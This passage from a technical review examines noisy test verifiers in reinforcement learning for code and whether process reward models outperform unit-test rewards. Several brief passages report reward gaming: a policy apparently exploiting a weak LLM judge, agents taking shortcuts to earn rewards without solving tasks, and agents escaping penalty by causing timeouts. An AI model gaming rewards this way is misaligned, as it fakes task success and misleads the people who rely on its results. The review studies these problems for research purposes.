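This is a particular risk for EGCA, which penalizes the first difference from the reference. If the real fault is in the tenth segment and each earlier segment has a 1% chance of differing harmlessly, a literal comparison would stop too early about 9% of the time. EGCA's debugger may recognize some of these differences as harmless.

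Agents' runs can diverge in the same way. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores an action by restoring the repository to its earlier state, trying a different action and letting the policy finish the task from there. The action's advantage is the original run's reward minus the alternative's, which is 1 if only the original run passes, −1 if only the alternative passes, and 0 if the results match. The method scores up to four actions per run. On SWE-bench Verified, a 14-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 41.7% of tasks, compared with 36.7% for outcome-only GRPO given the same training time on the same hardware.

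Each comparison uses two verdicts, and either can be wrong. If each verdict has a 5% chance of flipping, an action that makes no difference to the result still gets a score of 1 or −1 in 9.5% of comparisons. A wrong verdict on the original run affects every score for that run.

The method therefore assumes that tasks are deterministic, and its 3,472 training tasks all passed a consistency check with three reruns. This check finds frequent flakiness but misses most rare cases. For example, a task whose verdict flips 5% of the time will give three matching results 86% of the time.

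### How much noise outcome rewards tolerate

Training on outcome rewards can work despite many random errors in the rewards. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models on 374 MBPP problems with GRPO, using pass rate as the reward, and reversed some of the test results. They evaluated the models on 90 other problems using unaltered test results.

In the main experiment, each error reversed every test result for all 16 programs in a group. Qwen3 8B, which scored 0.487 before training, had these average scores late in training:

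| Share of groups reversed | Score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 |
| 10% | 0.884 |
| 20% | 0.884 |
| 30% | 0.870 |
| 40% | 0.806 |
| 50% | 0.355 |

At 20% noise, the loss was 0.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a 2.9-point loss to a 1.8-point gain. At 40% noise, the loss was 8.4 points.

Reversing a whole group changes the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability p, the average update before clipping is (1 − 2p) times the correct one. When p is 20%, the average update is 60% as large but still points in the right direction.

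Errors that affect only some results in a group can do more harm, because they change which programs rank above others. Plesner and colleagues compared four patterns, all with an error rate of 10%:

| What each error reverses | Qwen3 8B, final score | GLM4 9B, final score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All results for the whole group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test's results for the whole group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
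| All results for one program | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| One test result for one program | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Most of these settings had only one or two training runs, so the exact differences are uncertain. The experiment also left the reward's penalty for answers without a code block intact, so some of the improvement under noise may come from better formatting.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, approach the question through theory. They summarize a verifier's accuracy as

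J = P(pass | correct program) − P(pass | wrong program)

A perfect verifier has J = 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness has J = 0. In a simplified model of GRPO, the probability p of writing a wrong program changes over time as

dp/dt = −η · (J / σ) · p² · (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, p falls toward zero. If J is negative, p rises toward 1. As long as J is positive, noise changes how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. At J = 0.5, training takes roughly twice as long. Experiments with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems showed the predicted change from improvement to decline around J = 0.

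False passes and false failures reduce J equally, but in this theory false failures slow the end of training more. Once nearly every program is correct, false failures cause most of the remaining variation in reward, and the error rate then falls as 1/t, where t is training time, instead of 1/t². The experiments by Plesner and colleagues cannot test this, because swapping the two error rates in their design leaves the possible advantages and their probabilities essentially unchanged.

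Training can tolerate moderate noise in both the theory and the experiments, but the two give different results near the limit. Reversing 40% of results gives J = 0.2, so the theory predicts that training will eventually reach the same accuracy, but about five times more slowly. The 8.4-point loss might therefore disappear with longer training, but the experiment doesn't establish this. J also cannot explain why four patterns with the same error rate gave different results.

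### Errors that do not average out

Both studies assume that errors are random and that each new sample has an independent chance of a correct verdict. But weak tests make systematic errors. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studied verifiers that always misjudge outputs with a certain property, and found that training slowed, plateaued or collapsed depending on the type of error.

Plesner and colleagues replaced test execution with a language model judge that predicted the test results. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, its score peaked at 0.704 and ended at 0.652. The smaller judge's reward kept rising while the true score fell. This is consistent with the policy exploiting the judge's mistakes, but the experiment does not prove it.

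J can be good on average but negative for some problems, such as `longest_run` with the mistaken test for `[]`. Training on that problem reinforces the mistake even if the tests for every other problem are perfect.

The best evidence on naturally occurring false passes is more reassuring. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 250 MBPP problems, using either the original tests (about three per problem) or extra tests from MBPP+ (about 105 per problem). Everything else was the same, and each version had five training runs of 400 steps.

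The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but on new problems the model trained with the extra tests was only 0.20 points better, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.75 points.

Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded false passes and confirmed that 47.6% were wrong programs, not just harmless disagreements between test suites. The wrong programs did not become more common during training, and the untrained model already made the same kinds of mistake. In the largest category, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the policy had no single trick to learn. Larger models or longer training could give a different result.

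False passes were also concentrated in particular problems. Their share was 43.8 percentage points higher on training problems that an earlier check had flagged as weakly tested than on the others. This suggests the 33% calculation overstates how many prefixes get wrong labels and understates how consistently wrong the labels are on the affected problems.

### Why step labels may be less tolerant

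All these experiments used outcome rewards, and there are good reasons to doubt that the same tolerance applies to step labels. Outcome training keeps running the tests on new programs, so random errors in different updates can cancel out. Completion labels usually go into a fixed dataset, so a wrong label from a flaky test stays wrong each time the process reward model (PRM) trains on it. The PRM may then repeat the mistake on other problems, including ones with good tests.

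We can compare how well noisy tests distinguish good from bad at each level. Suppose correct programs pass 82% of the time and wrong ones 2% of the time, independently. The table shows the chance that something good gets a positive label minus the chance that something bad does, which is J when we judge finished programs:

| What gets the label | Perfect tests | Noisy tests |
|---|---|---|
| A finished program | 1.00 | 0.80 |
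| A prefix from which 50% of completions are correct | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| A prefix from which 5% of completions are correct | 0.64 | 0.38 |

The prefix labels follow the "any of 20" rule, and each comparison is with a lost prefix. Tests that are fairly accurate on finished programs therefore give much weaker labels on hard problems, where step-level supervision should be most useful.

Share-based labels are less sensitive to test noise. If a share p of completions is correct, the average label is 0.02 + 0.80p, so better prefixes still get higher labels on average. The noise reduces differences between prefixes by 20% without making false passes more frequent. But they cannot correct for tests that always accept the same wrong ending.

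### Fault rates in benchmarks and training environments

In 2023, the EvalPlus project, which later produced MBPP+, showed that HumanEval had weak tests. More recent audits cover whole repositories, where the tests also depend on installed packages, network access and build scripts.

Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, repeated 1,929 evaluations from an archive of self-improving coding agents, all on tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They ran each evaluation three times under normal conditions and three times with much less computing power. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*, audited the tasks and runs they used to train agents. The table also includes an audit by Rajan, which Zhang cites, and one by OpenAI, which Ding and colleagues cite:

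| Fault | Where | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tests accept at least one wrong patch | SWE-bench Verified and R2E-Gym | 25–28.5% of audited tasks |
| Task is broken, for example because it rejects correct patches | SWE-bench Pro | About 30% of public tasks |
| Grader wrongly applies the reference patch | Training tasks in *LEGO-RL* | About 2.5% of inspected tasks |
| Timeout or setup failure | Training runs in *LEGO-RL* | 2.4–7.1% of runs |
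| Result varies between normal reruns | SWE-bench Verified archive | 2 of 1,929 evaluations |
| Reruns agree with each other but not with the record | SWE-bench Verified archive | 23 of 1,929 evaluations |

These rates aren't directly comparable, because they measure different things and some of the audits chose their tasks deliberately. Still, persistent faults seem much more common than flakiness in these benchmarks, so experiments with random errors leave out much of the risk.

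The 23 lasting disagreements also show that test results can depend on the environment. Nine came from tests that needed an external web page, which the isolated reruns could not reach. Seven followed a change to the official list of required tests. The other seven had no identified cause and did not recur on a second computer.

If a grader applies the reference patch, every run passes. Under GRPO, such a task only wastes computation, but completion labels would mark every action on it as good. Du and colleagues also found shortcuts that let agents earn rewards without solving the task, and added safeguards against them.

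Tests written by agents may be less stable than those in established benchmarks. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) used static analysis to look for signs of flakiness in tests from open-source projects. On average, it flagged 43.5% of agents' tests and 30.1% of human-written ones, though a flag doesn't confirm that a test is flaky. Agents' tests contained more random values and file access, both of which could affect reproduction tests used as rewards.

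### Remedies and their costs

Adding tests can reduce false passes, but it can also increase false failures. If each test independently fails wrongly 1% of the time, a correct program passes all 100 tests in only 37% of runs. Generated tests can also be wrong, and EvalPlus users have reported mistaken tests and reference solutions in MBPP+. In Zhang's experiment, the extra tests removed the inflated reward but hardly improved the policy.

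Adding tests only where they are needed may be more efficient. Zhang took 16 samples per problem from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed extra ones. This count predicted where false passes would occur during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. The check still requires a stronger set of tests.

Repeating tests reduces random errors. If a correct program fails 18% of the time, taking the majority result of three independent test runs cuts this to about 9%. In one set of training runs by Du and colleagues, verification took 36 of an average 920 seconds per run, so two extra rounds would add about 8% to the total time. Repeating only failed tests would take less time, but it would give wrong programs extra chances to pass by luck. Repetition cannot fix a persistent fault, because the test will produce the same wrong result again.

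Another option is to quarantine unstable tests by removing them from the reward until someone repairs them. This keeps their random failures out of the reward, but leaves the behaviour they checked untested. Removing the whole task avoids that gap but reduces the amount of training data.

Sealed builds package all the required software in advance, so a change to an online package or a lost connection cannot alter the result. Du and colleagues found that packaging the grading software raised the median verification time from 2.7 to 3.8 seconds. New false failures can be a bigger problem than the delay. Ding and colleagues reconstructed a package cache based on the reference solution and tested it on SWE-bench Pro tasks chosen because their solutions changed a dependency. The reference solution passed on all 11 tasks, but the cache caused 6 of 15 other accepted patches to fail. Some of these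 needed package versions that the reference did not use. Supplying each patch's own packages fixed all six.

A training system should therefore check a sealed build with several correct solutions, not just the reference. Turning off network access alone caused no failures among 59 accepted patches whose grading conditions it changed, but that sample was too small to rule out a 3% failure rate.

Setup failures need a separate status, because a reward of zero would penalize the policy for errors it didn't cause. Suppose eight runs all solve a task, but one gets a zero because its environment failed to start. GRPO then gives that run an advantage of about −2.6 and each of the others about +0.4. Du and colleagues exclude such runs from the calculation, which wastes the computation spent on them. They also exclude runs that time out, so an agent that causes a timeout by starting an endless process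 may go unpenalized.

The rule for completion labels could also require two passing completions out of 20 instead of one. This would reduce the chance of mislabelling a lost prefix from 33% to 6%. But even with perfect tests, a prefix from which 5% of completions are correct would then get a positive label only 26% of the time, down from 64%.

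## Whether code process reward models beat unit-test rewards

Unit tests already provide a usable signal for most finished programs, so a process reward model (PRM) is worth using only if it improves on what tests alone provide. In training, a PRM is useful if a policy learns more from tests and PRM scores together than from tests alone. After training, users often have no tests, and a PRM is useful if it picks the best of several finished programs more reliably than an outcome reward model (ORM) does. A PRM could be useful in one of these settings but not the other.

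The table collects direct comparisons by three groups. Scores are pass@1 unless otherwise noted. The results from Dai and colleagues use the PRM for both line rewards and value initialization. The baseline for Ye and colleagues is the highest-scoring of four outcome-based methods on each measure.

| Use and source | Benchmark | Model | Baseline | With PRM | Gain in points | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
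| Training, Dai and colleagues | LiveCodeBench | Qwen2.5-7B | 27.5% | 30.1% | +2.6 | 612 |
| | LiveCodeBench | Doubao-Lite | 28.2% | 29.8% | +1.6 | 612 |
| | MBPP | Qwen2.5-7B | 62.4% | 65.4% | +3.0 | 500 |
| | MBPP | Doubao-Lite | 61.9% | 63.8% | +1.9 | 500 |
| | HumanEval | Qwen2.5-7B | 73.8% | 74.3% | +0.5 | 164 |
| | HumanEval | Doubao-Lite | 65.1% | 70.9% | +5.8 | 164 |
| Training, Ye and colleagues | MBPP | CodeT5+ 770M | 20.1% | 18.7% | −1.4 | 100 |
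| | MBPP, pass@80 | CodeT5+ 770M | 62.0% | 63.8% | +1.8 | 100 |
| | HumanEval | CodeT5+ 770M | 13.2% | 13.6% | +0.4 | 164 |
| Selection, Zhang and colleagues | LiveCodeBench | o4-mini | 79.4% | 80.9% | +1.5 | 131 |
| | LiveCodeBench | Qwen3-30B | 35.4% | 36.3% | +0.9 | 454 |
| | LiveCodeBench | GPT-4o-mini | 28.4% | 29.7% | +1.3 | 454 |
| | LiveCodeBench | DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 18.7% | 21.4% | +2.7 | 454 |
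| | LiveCodeBench | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 18.0% | 19.6% | +1.6 | 454 |

### Adding a PRM to test rewards

Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B solved 24.9% of LiveCodeBench problems. Training on test results alone raised this to 27.5%, and adding the PRM raised it to 30.1%, a gain of 2.6 points from each. Doubao-Lite gained 4.7 points from the tests and another 1.6 from the PRM.

The PRM raised the score in 17 of 18 comparisons, which covered two models, three benchmarks and three ways of using the PRM, and left it unchanged in the other. But the nine comparisons for each model share a single baseline run. If that run scored low by chance, all nine gains would look too large.

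The gains are close to what chance could produce. On LiveCodeBench, which has 612 problems, Qwen's gain of 2.6 points is about 16 problems and Doubao-Lite's gain of 1.6 points is about 10. The noise depends on how many problems only one of the two policies solves, which Dai and colleagues do not report. In the program-repair experiment with the reward allocator, 48 of 500 results changed, so 10% is a reasonable guess for LiveCodeBench. About 61 problems would then differ, and the standard deviation of the gain would be √61, or about 8 problems (1.3 points). Qwen's gain would be about 2.0 standard deviations and Doubao-Lite's about 1.3.

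That estimate leaves out variation between training runs. If repeating a run typically moved its overall score by one point, the standard deviation of the gain would rise to 1.9 points, and even Qwen's gain would be only 1.4 standard deviations.

Choosing the PRM's training data on the benchmark adds to the uncertainty. For Doubao-Lite, Dai and colleagues tried four selections of labelled programs:

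| Programs used to train the PRM | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|
| No PRM | 28.2% |
| All | 26.9% |
| All except problems with no recoverable program | 27.8% |
| Only problems with mixed results | 26.9% |
| Only failed programs with a recoverable prefix | 29.8% |

Three of the four PRMs made the policy worse, and the average over all four is 27.9%, slightly below the run without a PRM. The main results use the best selection, which was chosen on the same benchmark used for the final score. If the four runs differed only by chance, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, the best would on average beat their mean by about 1.3 points. Chance could therefore account for most of Doubao-Lite's 1.6-point gain. This is less of a concern for Qwen's gain, because the reported search used only Doubao-Lite.

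It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the step labels. Dai and colleagues started the PRM from the value function of their finished baseline run and then trained it on the labels. Value initialization therefore gives the new run the benefit of a full earlier training run as well as anything learned from the labels. Starting the new run from the old value function, without training it on the step labels, would separate the two effects, but the main results include no such control.

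### Longer programs and harder problems

If credit assignment is the reason a PRM helps, it should help more with long programs, where credit must be divided among more lines. Consistent with this, Dai and colleagues found that the PRM consistently improved results for responses longer than 100 tokens but had a neutral or slightly negative effect on shorter ones. They suggest that the policy has already explored short problems well, so the PRM adds little and behaves like a biased ORM.

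However, response length depends on the policy as well as the problem. If training with the PRM made some responses longer, the two policies' long responses would come from different problems, and comparing them could be misleading.

LiveCodeBench's difficulty levels don't have this weakness, and they show a different pattern. Qwen's score rose from 60.9% to 66.3% on easy problems and from 13.7% to 15.3% on medium ones, but only from 1.4% to 1.7% on hard ones. Doubao-Lite improved from 7.2% to 12.0% on medium problems, while its scores on easy and hard problems fell slightly. The PRM therefore helped mainly on problems that the policy could already sometimes solve. It did little on hard problems, where rewards are sparse and where Dai and colleagues had most hoped it would help. Label noise, which is worst on hard problems, may be one reason.

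They also report better exploration with the PRM. With 30 tries per problem, Doubao-Lite solved a nearly 4% higher share of the training problems. The comparison covers only training problems, so it doesn't show that the policy would explore new problems better.

### Replacing the test reward

In PRLCoder, Ye and colleagues use the PRM's line scores to replace the test reward during reinforcement learning, which is a harder task for the PRM than adding to that reward. Tests still supplied the PRM's labels, but the policy never receives a test result for its own programs.

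The first version of the paper claims a 5.1% improvement over outcome supervision in one place and 4.4% in another. On MBPP, PRLCoder's lead over the strongest outcome-based method was smaller than either figure, at 1.8 points for pass@80, or about two of 100 problems. The 5.1% may be a relative gain over the average of the four outcome-based methods (63.8% compared with 60.7%). On HumanEval, PRLCoder's lead at pass@1 was less than one problem.

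PRLCoder's pass@1 on MBPP was 18.7%, below the 20.1% achieved with one of the ORMs. Training with that ORM raised the policy's pass@1 at the expense of variety, since pass@80 fell from 60.3% before reinforcement learning to 57.9%. PRLCoder raised both measures.

PRLCoder's clearest advantage was on the MBPP problems with the longest reference solutions. Reference solution length is the same for every policy, so grouping problems by it tests the effect of length better than sorting by response length. PRLCoder solved 59.6% of these problems at pass@80, compared with 53.4% for the best outcome-based method. Much of this lead did not require line-by-line rewards in reinforcement learning, since the policy reached 57.2% when the PRM only helped select programs for ordinary fine-tuning. The group was drawn from only 100 problems, so the six-point lead may come from just two or three problems.

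Ye and colleagues say that the PRM and the compiler-based reward models were trained on different data, which makes a direct comparison difficult. The abstract of their EMNLP 2025 version claims more narrowly that process supervision does better on complex tasks. It also reports good results from direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse outputs without running a separate reward model.

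### Choosing among finished programs

In the selection experiments by Zhang and colleagues, each model wrote eight programs per problem and a scorer picked one. With o4-mini, FunPRM's picks solved 106 of 131 problems and the ORM's solved 104. Even if the scorers' results differed on only two problems, the same scorer would win both by chance half the time.

One FunPRM ablation weakens the result further. Without the prompt that divides code into functions, FunPRM is effectively an ORM, and it solved 105 problems. This version scores code differently from the baseline ORM. It compares the probabilities that a language model assigns to "+" and "−", while the baseline replaces the language model's output layer with a classifier. Dividing the code into functions may therefore account for only one additional solved problem.

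The results for the other four models are more persuasive. On LiveCodeBench, FunPRM beat the ORM by roughly 4 to 12 problems out of 454. It also beat the ORM for all four models on BigCodeBench, a benchmark of practical tasks that use many software libraries, by roughly 2 to 14 problems out of 340.

But the ORM was a weak baseline on BigCodeBench, where it didn't improve the scores of two models. GPT-4o-mini solved 41.8% of the problems without selection and 40.6% when the ORM chose among its eight programs. For DeepSeek-Coder, the scores were 40.9% and 40.6%. FunPRM's two largest leads over the ORM, of 3.2 and 4.2 points, came with these two models.

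The function prompt could also explain part of FunPRM's lead, since the prompt itself may help a model write better programs. Testing the prompt without a scorer, or giving both scorers the same candidates written with it, would measure this effect.

Skywork-PRM, which treats each line as a step, beat the ORM in five of nine comparisons across the five models and two benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench it led by 0.7 to 0.9 points for the three weakest models but trailed by 1.5 points with Qwen3-30B and 1.3 with o4-mini. The ORM had trained on older problems from the same two benchmarks, while Skywork-PRM is a ready-made model for both mathematics and code. These results are therefore weak evidence on whether lines are worse than whole programs as units for scoring.

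Zhang and colleagues left ORPS and CodePRM out of their comparison because both need to run code on public tests, which some benchmarks do not include in the problem statement. Leaving them out is fair for a user with no tests, but for a user who has a few, running them may be a much better way to choose a solution than any learned score.

### How much better selection could get

*Keep the Lineages Alive* gives a sense of how much a better scorer could add to a good ORM. In its experiments, two language models each produced 16 programs per problem, and an open ORM called AceCodeRM-7B picked one. With the paper's own sampling method, the results were:

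| Model and benchmark | At least one correct program | Majority vote | Chosen by the ORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-7B, HumanEval | 75.0% | 47.0% | 67.1% |
| LLaDA-1.5, HumanEval | 59.8% | 41.5% | 56.1% |
| Dream-7B, MBPP | 70.8% | 55.6% | 62.0% |
| LLaDA-1.5, MBPP | 58.7% | 41.3% | 50.6% |

A PRM could have gained at most about 4 to 9 points over the ORM, because that is how much a perfect scorer would have gained. The room for improvement may be larger on new problems if AceCodeRM-7B saw the benchmarks in training, which the paper does not check. The 4-to-9-point limit applies only to ranking finished programs. A PRM can also guide generation by showing which partial programs to continue, which an ORM is not trained to do.

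*Keep the Lineages Alive* uses a PRM in this way for mathematics but not for code, because its search found no suitable code model. Most of the open code reward models it found were ORMs. Neither of the two step-level models has a declared licence. CodePRM comes as two small sets of additional weights, and SWE-Shepherd scores the actions of repository agents instead of partial functions. Other researchers therefore have few ways to check the published gains without training a PRM themselves. They could use Skywork-PRM, but its mixed results make it a poor substitute for models trained specifically on code.

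### Evidence against trained PRMs

Yu and colleagues argue that code generation does not need a trained PRM at all. They compared their search method, ORPS, with two PRMs on the LBPP benchmark, using the same number of model calls for each method:

| Scorer | 20 calls | 50 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM trained on GPT-4o labels | 44.4% | 37.0% | 35.8% |
| PRM trained on human-checked labels | 40.7% | 38.3% | 42.0% |
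| ORPS, execution and self-critique | 48.4% | 55.6% | 64.2% |

ORPS improved with more calls, while the PRM trained on GPT-4o labels got worse. After 100 calls, the PRM's score was below the 40.1% that the same model achieved with a single chain of reasoning. The decline may be because a longer search is more likely to find something that a flawed scorer overrates, although the drop of about 14 problems could partly be noise.

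However, these PRMs were weak. One learned from 13,644 labels by GPT-4o and the other from 836 steps that three of the researchers had checked by hand, far fewer than Lightman and colleagues used for mathematics. The human judgments were also inconsistent, with an agreement of 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. More importantly, both PRMs judged lines of reasoning text rather than code.

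Execution probably accounts for much of the gap, since ORPS without execution results did about as well as the better PRM with 20 calls. The experiment is good evidence for running programs whenever possible, but it doesn't show that a model's own critique is better than a trained PRM with access to the same execution results.

Yu and colleagues compared scoring whole attempts with scoring individual lines of reasoning. The two versions that scored whole attempts solved 37.0% and 59.9% of the problems, while the two that scored lines solved 32.1% and 38.3%. Yu and colleagues explain that a line contains only part of a thought, so a scorer has little to judge. CodePRM's developers had already met the same difficulty.

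DeepSeek had already turned away from PRMs for large-scale training, and its 2025 report on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 lists them among its unsuccessful attempts. The report explains that steps are hard to define in general reasoning, that it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct, and that a learned PRM invites reward hacking and takes substantial resources to retrain. It adds that PRMs can still help to rank answers or guide a search. The report shows what one leading laboratory found practical at the time, but it contains no measured comparison and concerns reasoning in general. Code can at least be divided by a clear rule, such as at newlines or functions, and tests can label the parts automatically.

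In their survey, Masud and colleagues recommend using process rewards for code generation only to shape the test reward, and keeping them consistent with the final test results. The experiments support this caution about process rewards more than they support using them for shaping, since three of the four PRMs for Doubao-Lite lowered the score.

### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison has to include the computation used for labelling. Dai and colleagues may have needed 12 million completions for their labels, about 15 times the number of programs sampled in each training run of the pass-rate study. The actual computation may be much lower than this ratio suggests, because many searches would stop early and a completion is shorter than a whole program, but it is unlikely to be negligible.

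The unit-test baseline should get the same budget, which it could use for larger groups. On a problem that the policy solves once in a hundred tries, enlarging the group from 16 programs to 256 would cut the chance that no program succeeds from 85% to 8%. This would make the reward less sparse without adding a learned scorer that the policy could exploit.

The completions generated to label a PRM's training data could also train an ORM, because each one produces a finished program with a test result. The ORM in the FunPRM experiments trained only on final solutions and used none of the partial-solution data. A stronger baseline would add the finished programs from the completions and use the same model, scoring method and candidates as the PRM. With enough data, such an ORM might eliminate the PRM's advantage.

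The PRM and the unit-test baseline also need to use the same tests. If the PRM's labels come from a larger test suite than the baseline's rewards, the comparison partly measures the value of the extra tests. The final evaluation should use separate, stronger tests, and researchers should choose the PRM's training data and reward weights using problems outside that evaluation.

A control with uninformative step scores, like EGCA's random locations, would show whether the scores themselves matter in training. For a PRM, the control could shuffle the line scores within each program, which preserves their total but removes the information about where the mistake is.

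Detecting gains this small takes more data than these studies used. If two policies differ on 10% of problems, an experiment needs nearly 2,000 problems to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point gain at the 5% significance level. Scores also vary between training runs. If their standard deviation is one point, detecting the same gain takes at least four runs with each reward, even on a fixed set of problems. Selection takes less compute to test because researchers can draw new sets of candidates without training another policy. They should still train each scorer several times.

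The comparison also needs to be run with current models. The policies in the training experiments had roughly 7 billion parameters or fewer, and the strongest model in the selection experiments, o4-mini, dates from 2025. A stronger policy can recover from more mistakes, so fewer prefixes count as lost and completion labels may contain less information about errors. It also solves more of the hard problems at least occasionally, which gives a PRM training signal on problems where older policies provided almost none. These effects oppose each other, so the gains for small models are a poor guide to the gains for larger ones. The agent experiments used newer and often larger models, but most of their scorers judged whole runs.
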